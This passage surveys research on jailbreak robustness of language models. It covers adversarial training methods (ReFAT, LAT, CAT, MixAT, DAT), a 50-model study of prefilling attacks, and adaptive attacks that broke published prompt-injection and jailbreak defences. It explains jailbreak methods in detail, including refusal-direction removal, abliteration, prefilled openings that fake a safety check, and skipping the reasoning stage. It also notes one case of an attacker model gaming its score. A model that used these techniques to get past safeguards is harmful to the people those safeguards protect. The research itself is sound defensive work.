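Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with ReFAT and with ordinary refusal training, using the same 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also tested R2D2, CAT and a Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT and released. R2D2 had memory problems and became unstable on Gemma.

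The table shows success rates on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. The templates are a fixed set, while GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN search for damaging prompts. In the "direction removed" attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to remove the refusal direction as the model runs. The last column shows how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model answered.

| Model and training | Templates | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Direction removed | MMLU | Harmless answered |
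|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.1% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 7.2% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 50.8% | 65.0% | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 6.3% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 43.9% | 64.4% | 90.2% |
| CAT | 8.0% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 36.5% | 65.0% | 96.6% |
| LAT | 6.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 5.5% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 65.2% | 97.6% |
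| Mistral-7B, original | 72.9% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 58.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 15.3% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 19.2% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 44.6% | 57.2% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 10.1% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 67.2% | 57.6% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 6.5% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 21.1% | 58.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 26.2% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 92.8% | 52.0% | 89.2% |
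| Refusal training | 9.9% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 44.2% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CAT | 9.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% | 87.9% |
| ReFAT | 9.9% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 18.8% | 52.4% | 88.7% |

On Mistral, ordinary refusal training cut the fixed templates' success rate by 79% but GCG's by only 9%. On Gemma, refusal training and ReFAT did equally well against the templates, but GCG succeeded nearly five times as often after refusal training as after ReFAT. Testing only the templates would have missed this difference. On Llama-3-8B, however, refusal training helped little against either kind of attack.

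The benefit of adversarial training also depended on the attack. On Mistral, compared with refusal training, R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 35 points but PAIR's by only four, and CAT slightly raised PAIR's. ReFAT cut both rates substantially, but it still failed against some GCG strings that pushed the model into Italian or slang, perhaps because the harmless requests used to calculate the refusal direction were all in ordinary English.

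The figures for harmless requests probably understate over-refusal. Yu and colleagues found that the released LAT model answered 98.0% of requests from the XSTest benchmark, while Dékány and colleagues found 63.6%. CAT on Llama-3-8B scored 96.6% in one study and 48.4% in the other. Yu and colleagues had added XSTest examples to their training data, which may have raised CAT's score. This cannot explain the difference for the LAT model, which Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained, so some of that difference must come from how the two teams counted refusals.

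### When the attacker has the weights

ReFAT was the only method that gave strong protection when the attacker removed the refusal direction, which is the change ReFAT trains against. LAT also alters hidden states, but the attack still succeeded against it on 45.0% of requests.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined this weakness more closely in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the original refused 20.4% of harmful requests, a version trained with altered embeddings refused 38.1%, and a LAT version refused 16.9%. The margins of error for the original and LAT versions overlap, so LAT may not have made the model worse, but it did not help.

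Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the LAT model represented harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal across many directions, which would have made it harder to remove.

An attacker who has the weights can also alter embeddings without keeping to CAT's size limit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that such an attack broke all the models they tested, including the adversarially trained ones.

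### Combining varied prompts with a search

R2D2 and CAT both search close to the requests in their training data. Dékány and colleagues suspected that this left too many natural rewordings uncovered. Their method, MixAT, rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for damaging changes to the embeddings of the rewritten version. They compared MixAT with CAT and with training on the rewrites alone, which is a form of augmentation.

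The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as an attack.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Search only (CAT) | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewrites and search (MixAT) | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |

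Training on either persuasive rewrites or search-based attacks alone left the model vulnerable to the other, but training on both stopped most attacks. On Zephyr-7B, training on rewrites cut the success rate of similar rewrites from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG, a search-based attack, still succeeded on 55% of requests. R2D2, which trains against GCG, reduced GCG's success rate to zero, but persuasive rewrites still succeeded on 65% of requests.

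The search for attacks also had to be repeated as the model changed during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% for Llama-3-8B. For Zephyr-7B, it rose to 25% from a baseline that the paper gives as both 12.5% and 15%.

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost only about $11, but MixAT made models refuse many harmless requests. The original models answered at least 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest. After MixAT, Zephyr-7B answered 74%, and the other three models answered between 40% and 47%.

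### An attack that MixAT had not covered

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) found that MixAT also had a large gap. The attack used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position and so can write a request that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. These requests succeeded on 77% of 100 test cases against Llama-3-8B trained with a version of MixAT that also included GCG strings.

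Their own method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), trains on such requests and adds CAT's search over embeddings. They also tested the two parts separately. The Best-of-N attack in the table sends many randomly altered copies of a request.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | At least one attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
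| Search only (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training with search and training on varied prompts each left 88% of requests open to at least one attack, but different attacks succeeded. CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but failed against the diffusion prompts, while training on diffusion prompts had the opposite result.

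This comparison favours DAT because only DAT had trained on prompts from the same sampling method as the strongest attack in the test. The five attacks tested also left out past-tense rewordings, which Hu and colleagues cite as an example of the gap they want to close.

Hu and colleagues also filtered the diffusion prompts. For each harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the original model. When they trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the diffusion attack succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 22% after training on the 16 most effective, at a similar level of over-refusal. Selecting prompts that broke the model therefore mattered even before the search over embeddings began.

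### Adversarial training in larger systems

These comparisons used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023 or 2024. Google has used adversarial training on a larger model, Gemini 2.5, to defend against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's researchers first attacked an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, trying to make it leak private information from a user's conversation. In every setting, at least one of three search methods found an injected text that worked on more than 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

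To make training data for Gemini 2.5, the researchers showed a language model successful attacks found by direct search and had it write new ones for other situations. This augmentation produced thousands of varied attacks in the number of steps that the search needed to find a handful, but it may miss weaknesses unlike those already found.

Adversarially trained models also need to be tested against attackers who can adapt to them. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) write in *Training with Honeypots* that defences built into a model have been little studied against such attackers, particularly those who can alter embeddings. They built an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to rewrite requests and can also supply the opening of the answer. It records its most successful attempts and can draw on thousands of existing jailbreaks. None of the adversarial training methods above searched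 over rewordings and answer openings together in this way.

The role of adversarial training in the strongest commercial models is unclear. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* concludes that Anthropic's models stand out for "their resistance to framing, not to search", but its tests can't show which kind of training produced that resistance.

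## Fifty open-weight models under prefilling attacks

Safety recovery examples sharply reduced the success of prefilling on the few models that researchers trained with them. It is less clear how well the models that companies release resist the attack. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, published a test of 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Most models answered nearly every harmful request if the attacker could try many kinds of opening. Openings that agreed to help, the best-known kind, were among the least effective.

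### Openings, judges and two success rates

The main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers prepared 23 kinds of opening with five variants each, or 115 openings. They generated 20 of the kinds with a publicly available version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that had already been abliterated, meaning its weights had been edited to remove refusals. Short programs made the other three by garbling some of the text.

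This attack is static and needs little compute. The openings did not depend on the model under test, and the attack did not use that model's gradients or replies to improve them.

Two judge models read each answer without seeing the opening. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored it from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone cause harm, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. In the main results, an answer counted as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful.

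The study reports one success rate for the best single strategy, meaning one kind of opening, and another that counts a request as a success if any strategy works on it. An attacker has five tries at each request with a single strategy and 115 with all of them. If one strategy works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the best single strategy scores 50%, but the any-strategy rate is 100%.

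The researchers sorted the answers to the 115 plain baseline requests into 23 groups of five. They reported both the overall rate and the best group's rate, so each prefilling figure has a matching baseline.

### Results on recent models

The table covers the large, recent models that Struppek and colleagues feature. For GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker left the reasoning stage empty and supplied the start of the final answer. For the other reasoning models, the attacker supplied the start of the reasoning.

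| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
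| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

The paper's text puts the best strategy on Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90%, but its own results table gives 87.2%.

Extra attempts explain little of this, except on DeepSeek-R1, which answered most of the requests without any prefill. Given 115 tries at each of the 179 requests, Qwen3-Next Thinking answered only one request without a prefill, but 135 when each try used a different prefill. Success rates were also high on a broader set of 313 requests about fraud, hate speech, violence and other subjects, where the any-strategy rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking was 79.6%.

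Thirteen of the 50 models are base models, which have had no refusal training, so their compliance is unsurprising and they are more useful for comparison. With five plain tries, the base version of Qwen3-14B answered 33.5% of requests, while the trained version answered 3.9% with its reasoning skipped. With the best prefill, both answered 89.4%. This is what one would expect if refusal training mainly affected how an answer starts, but Alibaba's training changed much more than refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

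Larger models did not generally resist prefilling better. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the success rate for five attempts without prefilling fell from 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 36.3% for the 70-billion and 23.5% for the 405-billion. With the best prefill, the rates for the same three models were 93.3%, 93.3% and 91.1%. Larger models did worse in one family, the 2507 version of Qwen3 Thinking, where the any-strategy rate rose from 69.8% for the smallest model to 84.4% for the largest.

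### Familiar and unfamiliar openings

The kind of opening mattered far more than model size. The next table gives average success rates across the six models above. The attacker gets five tries per request in every row except the last, where it gets 115.

| Opening | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| General agreement that does not mention the request | 19.6% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
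| Announcement that step-by-step instructions follow | 67.3% |
| Invented citation of research on the topic | 67.5% |
| Imitation of a system message that approves the request | 73.7% |
| Best single kind for each model | 78.6% |
| Any kind | 94.7% |

A developer who tested only general-agreement openings would find that prefilling works on about one request in five. An attacker who picked the best kind of opening for each model would succeed on almost four in five. Both make the same number of tries, so the difference comes from the choice of opening. The researchers identified the best kinds from these same results, which slightly overstates the attacker's success, but chance alone could not produce a gap of 59 percentage points on 179 requests.

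In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) found that varying the opening also helped attackers on smaller models. Trying three easily written openings succeeded on 22% of requests to Gemma-7B, 90% to Llama-3.1-8B and 99% to Qwen3-8B, an improvement of up to 38% over the standard agreeing phrase.

Developers may have trained their models to resist the openings that researchers have described since at least 2023, and this resistance may not extend to unfamiliar ones. That would match the results for reworded requests and image corruptions, where augmentation helped most with alterations like those in the training data.

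However, general agreement may also be a weak opening for reasons unrelated to training. It gives the model no harmful content to continue, so a refusal or a vague answer still fits. Openings that mentioned the topic usually did better. Garbled openings, such as reversed words, were also among the least effective, although developers are unlikely to have trained against many of them. They probably failed because they make the text harder to continue. Comparing the same openings on base models and their trained versions would help separate the effects of training and wording.

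Safety training that mostly uses agreeing phrases as prefills would cover the openings an attacker has least reason to use. For example, *INSEP* (2026), a defence against abliteration, draws its training prefills from a pool of 86 such phrases. The recovery examples Qi and colleagues proposed are broader because they start with the first words of an actual harmful answer. They might therefore protect better against openings that begin giving instructions than against a fake citation or system message. Struppek and colleagues did not test any model known to have been trained on these recovery examples.

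### Resistance that depended on the reasoning stage

GPT-OSS-120B's protection also failed when the attack changed. OpenAI's format for this model separates the reasoning from the final answer. When the opening came at the start of the reasoning, the model usually wrote that the request was not allowed, then refused it. Even with all 115 openings available, the attack succeeded on only 25.1% of requests.

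The attacker can instead close the reasoning stage before the model writes anything, then supply the start of the final answer. This raised the any-strategy rate to 100%, and to 99.4% on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the increase came from the missing reasoning alone. With an empty reasoning stage and no opening words, 115 tries succeeded on 29.6% of requests, compared with 0.6% when the model reasoned normally. A developer who tested prefills only in the reasoning stage would have missed this vulnerability.

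Skipping the reasoning also makes the model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on a set of maths problems, but most kinds of opening cut this by 10 to 54 percentage points when the reasoning was empty. The loss may not matter to an attacker who wants facts, but it would matter if the request needed several steps of calculation.

Struppek and colleagues therefore wrote an opening specifically for GPT-OSS-120B. They read its replies to borderline requests outside the test set and found that its reasoning usually starts with a short safety check. Their opening imitated this check but ended by stating that the request was safe. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, about the same as the best general opening with the reasoning left empty, and lowered the maths score by only 4.8 points. Harmful answers were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens instead of 1,754.

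A tailored opening also worked on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant model in the first table. The best general opening had a success rate of 32.4%. Imitating the way this model reasons about harm raised the rate to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning straight after the imitation raised it to 83.8%.

These were the only adaptive attacks in the study, and the researchers wrote them by hand with little refinement. They did not run an automated search for the best opening. Apart from errors by the judges, all the success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

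### Limits of the evidence

The study does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Most developers do not disclose whether they trained on safety recovery examples, so a vulnerable model may have been trained without them or may have failed despite them. The resistance of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage could come from recovery examples, reinforcement learning on its reasoning, or something else. A controlled test would train two copies of a model, one with recovery examples and one without, and attack both with all 23 kinds of opening.

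The success rates also depend on what counts as a harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models often wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these responses as successful attacks, since the instructions were usually well organised and anyone who runs the model can read them. If a service hid the reasoning from its users, the same responses might do no harm.

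Such responses may be one reason the two judges often disagreed. The table shows success rates when each judge decided alone and when both had to agree.

| Model and measure | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, best single strategy | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, any strategy | 95.5% | 100% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning prefilled, any strategy | 40.2% | 84.4% | 25.1% |
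| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty, any strategy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-Next Thinking looks fairly resistant to a single strategy only because an attack counted as successful when both judges rated the same answer harmful. In one published example, the model listed considerations for a chemical attack and then refused. GPT-OSS-Safeguard gave this answer 4 out of 5, while Qwen3Guard labelled it harmless. Requiring agreement reduces false positives but can discard successful attacks. Struppek and colleagues read some answers themselves and found a few errors in both directions, but do not think these affect the overall trends.

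The study did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, because that would have required weapons specialists. The requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning. The results therefore show that prefilling gets past refusals, but not how much practical help the answers would give someone trying to build a weapon.

### Who can supply the start of an answer

Anyone running an open-weight model can mount this attack with a few lines of code and switch off any filter, so training is the main defence left.

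The attack is possible on a hosted model only if the provider's API accepts a partly written answer. In 2025, Anthropic recommended prefilling in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* as a way to skip introductions or make Claude answer in a fixed data format. It has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilling either model's answer returns an error. Both models came out in November 2026, and the same rule already applied to Fable 5.1.

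TrendAI, a security company that sells a tool for such tests, compares several other services in *Sockpuppeting* (April 2026). It quotes an OpenAI engineer who wrote that OpenAI had no plans to offer prefilling because it is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". LiteLLM is software that connects to many providers, and its documentation, *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, lists two more services that accept prefills. The table gives the latest date for which each source supports the entry.

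| Where the model runs | Prefilled answers | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Rejected | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Rejected | April 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | Rejected | April 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted | April 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI, Claude Opus 4.6 | Rejected | April 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Accepted | April 2026 |
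| DeepSeek and Mistral | Accepted | May 2026 |
| Common software for running open-weight models | Accepted by default | April 2026 |

Only the Anthropic entry is recent enough to describe the end of 2026. Google, for example, has released several newer Gemini models since April, and their interfaces may handle prefills differently. The same model can also be open to the attack on one service but not another. OpenAI rejected prefills for GPT-4o, but TrendAI could send them to the model through Azure.

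A prefilling attack can fail even when the interface accepts prefills. TrendAI made 420 attempts on each model to obtain malicious code or the developer's hidden instructions. It succeeded in 15.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.4% on GPT-4o. These figures are not comparable with the FAR.AI results, because they are shares of attempts rather than requests and the tasks were much less dangerous. Many of the successes relied on invented earlier turns in the conversation as well as a prefilled opening.

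Rejecting prefills completely stops this attack on a closed model, however the model was trained. It protects an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 much less, because an attacker blocked by Bedrock can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

An attacker with the weights could also remove the refusals through abliteration. Struppek and colleagues compared the two approaches on requests where prefilling had worked, using GPT-5.2 to judge which answer was more detailed. On GPT-OSS-120B, it chose the prefilled answer 86.9% of the time. It chose the abliterated model's answer 85.8% of the time on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Training a model to resist every prefilled opening would still leave an attacker with another way to get the same information.

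## Published defences attacked again by adaptive attackers

Researchers usually test their own defences, and they have less reason than an attacker to keep searching after the first few attacks fail. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences again. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Three of the defences change the model's training, and two of those rely on data augmentation.

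### How the attacks searched

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed text, scored the target's response, and used the best attempts to write new ones. The researchers ran this loop with reinforcement learning, random search, gradients and people.

The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions on each task, with five attempts per session, and could read the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence. After each attempt, it received the target's reply and a score. The score used the probabilities that the target assigned to the text the attacker was trying to elicit, so this attacker had more than prompt-only access.

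The random search kept a pool of attack texts and had a language model rewrite promising ones based on the target's responses, with up to 800 queries per task. The team used the gradient attack, GCG, against only one defence. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to exploit the scoring. Against one defence, it raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, without revealing any real weakness.

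### Defences that leave training unchanged

Nine of the 12 defences add a prompt, a filter or a detector to an existing model. The table shows results for seven of them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar while an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads.

| Added defence | Fixed attack | Random search | Tasks completed without an attack |
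|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 57.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39.2% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. The other four are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe.

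MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but few of the attacks found by search. PIGuard did best against the search, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew the defence's design. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

The remaining two are RPO, an optimised prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks, and DataSentinel, a trained detector. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests and GCG succeeded on 96%.

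### Defences that change training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) defends against prompt injection by training a model to follow only the instructions that an application's developer has written. It augments the training data with two fixed types of injection. About half of the training examples were ordinary. A quarter had an instruction from another example inserted into the data that the model had to process. The last quarter also had a fake answer before the inserted instruction, to suggest that the first task was finished. The model learned to answer the original instruction in every case.

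*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with direct preference optimization. It put the planted instruction at the start of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%, and used fake answers in the other 10%. When planted instructions always came last in training, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request. It completed 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84.5% after training with varied positions.

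Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, is a borderline case. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained on a fixed set of harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, and a second set of ordinary conversations and refusals. Let h be the model's hidden states during training and h₀ those of the original model. For a harmful example x and an ordinary one x′, training minimises

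a · max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + b · ‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖,

where cos is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term disrupts the internal states that produce harmful text, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. The weight a shrinks during training while b grows. Like safety recovery examples, the data put the model partway into a harmful answer. But the loss acts on hidden states and does not teach the model to write a particular refusal.

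The next table compares the original results with the new ones. The original figures are for Llama-7B with StruQ, Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign and Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, original paper | Most successful search, original paper | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | at most 1% | 58% (GCG) | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% (AgentDojo) | 47.1% (GCG) | 96% (AgentDojo) |
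| Circuit Breakers | 0.0% (hand-written prompts) | 9.6% (altered embeddings) | 100% |

The first two papers had already reported that GCG succeeded about half the time, so their near-zero success rates applied only to fixed attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* also acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, including those by Nasr and colleagues.

The original evidence for Circuit Breakers was much stronger. Zou and colleagues tested nine kinds of attack, including ones that needed the model's weights, and the average success rate on Llama-3-8B, counting plain requests, was 3.8%. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to the embedding attack. The reinforcement-learning attacker later showed that an attack using ordinary text could do the same.

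Running the same attack on the same model with and without augmentation-based training is the fairest test of what the training contributed. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, a fixed attack's success rate fell from 35% on the original Llama-3.3-70B to 5% on the Meta-SecAlign version, while the random search's fell only from 100% to 96%.

### The precedent in image recognition

Image recognition went through the same cycle several years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them deprived the attacker of useful gradients, for example by altering the picture at random or adding a step that has no gradient. Gradient attacks then failed, even though changes to the picture could still fool the model. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the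 other partly, within the limits that the original papers had set for an attacker.

Suppose that a defence cleans up a picture x with a step g and then classifies the result with f. If g has no usable gradient, the attacker cannot calculate how a change to x affects f(g(x)). But cleaning changes the picture only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can act as if g changed nothing when calculating the gradient:

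gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

The attacker still runs the whole defence to check whether each attack works. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image, and it was still 32.8% accurate under its designers' strongest attack. They described an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

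The two defences that withstood the new attacks both trained on adversarial images, but one was far more robust. Standard adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The other method generated adversarial images against an earlier model, added them to the training data, and used only a weak one-step attack on the current model. It kept about 15% accuracy at half that budget, where standard adversarial training exceeds 70%.

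Adversarial training with a weak attack can also leave a model less robust than training with a standard one. One defence re-encoded the colours in each picture and trained against an attack designed for that encoding. Its accuracy was 80% against that attack but 30% against the new attack, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding.

By 2020, nearly all new vision defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using well-known techniques. Most of the 13 gave no extra robustness.

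### Errors that recur

Tramèr and colleagues found that many researchers had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a score that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Some stopped their search too early, or attacked a complicated defence as a whole when attacking one weak component would have been enough. Each defence needed a different attack, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing.

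Nasr and colleagues think language model defences are tested even more poorly than vision defences were a decade ago. Many papers use only fixed prompts from earlier work. Others run a general-purpose attack such as GCG on a small budget without adapting it to the defence.

Some failed searches can be detected. Athalye and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack with less access to the model beats one with more, whether random sampling finds failures that gradients miss, and whether a larger budget fails to help. Any of these suggests that the search is poor. By the same reasoning, the search was probably poor when a trained attacker did worse than a set of old jailbreaks on consistency-trained models.

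Even the new attacks were not the strongest possible. People and the random search both attempted 29 AgentDojo scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best individual among those who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

### Do real attackers have such large budgets?

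Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much computing it takes to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of protection cryptography does. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that one image classifier is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

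That is a reasonable standard for a claim of worst-case robustness, but a company running a service may also care how many queries an attack takes. Many attackers will give up after a few failures, and each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice them. Successful random searches took a median of 14 queries on the original Llama-3.3-70B and 37 on Meta-SecAlign. Blocking attackers after 20 queries would therefore stop at least half of the otherwise successful searches on Meta-SecAlign, but at most half on the original model.

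In the human competition, some defences also appeared to increase the number of attempts an attack needs. On the one task tested with MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 575 tries instead of 20 for a 90% chance of success. Other defences gave no such benefit. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share that succeeded rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, perhaps because participants differed in skill or effort.

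An attacker can often avoid these costs. Anyone can download Meta-SecAlign and test attacks on a private copy, where no company can count the failed attempts. A successful attack text may also work many times, as Google's researchers found in tests on Gemini 2.0.

Adaptive attacks can succeed even with a small budget. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) gave an attacking model ten attempts per request and ran it on a consumer graphics card in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their defence adds markers and a safety reminder to the prompt, then has the model review its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 9.7% with one fixed prompt to 45.0% with ten adaptive attempts. Without the defence, it rose from 34.0% to 74.3%.

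Most of that increase came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 with the defence, compared with 70 without it. The defence therefore helped against a modest attacker, but much less than the fixed test suggested. It also raised over-refusal from 9.6% to 19.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### What the failures imply for augmentation

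Prompts, filters and detectors failed too, so augmentation cannot be the common cause. Searching for attacks during training does not guarantee success. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a detector trained by alternating between searching for attacks and learning to catch them. It reports that the detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks and also did well against three adaptive ones. Yet Nasr and colleagues got past the detector in every case and redirected the protected model about as well as they could an undefended one.

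Their results also provide little direct evidence about refusals. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign use augmentation, but they teach a model to ignore planted instructions rather than to decline harmful requests. Circuit Breakers addresses harmful requests, but it uses an unusual loss function. None of the 12 defences used reworded requests or safety recovery examples.

The results are still relevant because they show augmentation failing in the same way on a closely related task. Nasr and colleagues describe the training examples for all three defences as partly produced by optimisation, but the original papers describe fixed data, which makes the defences closer to ordinary augmentation. The attack on StruQ used the same target phrase as the original test, so the failure came from new wording around that phrase rather than from a new goal.

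Nasr and colleagues conclude that training gives meaningful robustness only when it searches for attacks on the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. The vision results support this. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few vision defences that survive adaptive tests, but notes that the protection does not carry over to other threat models.

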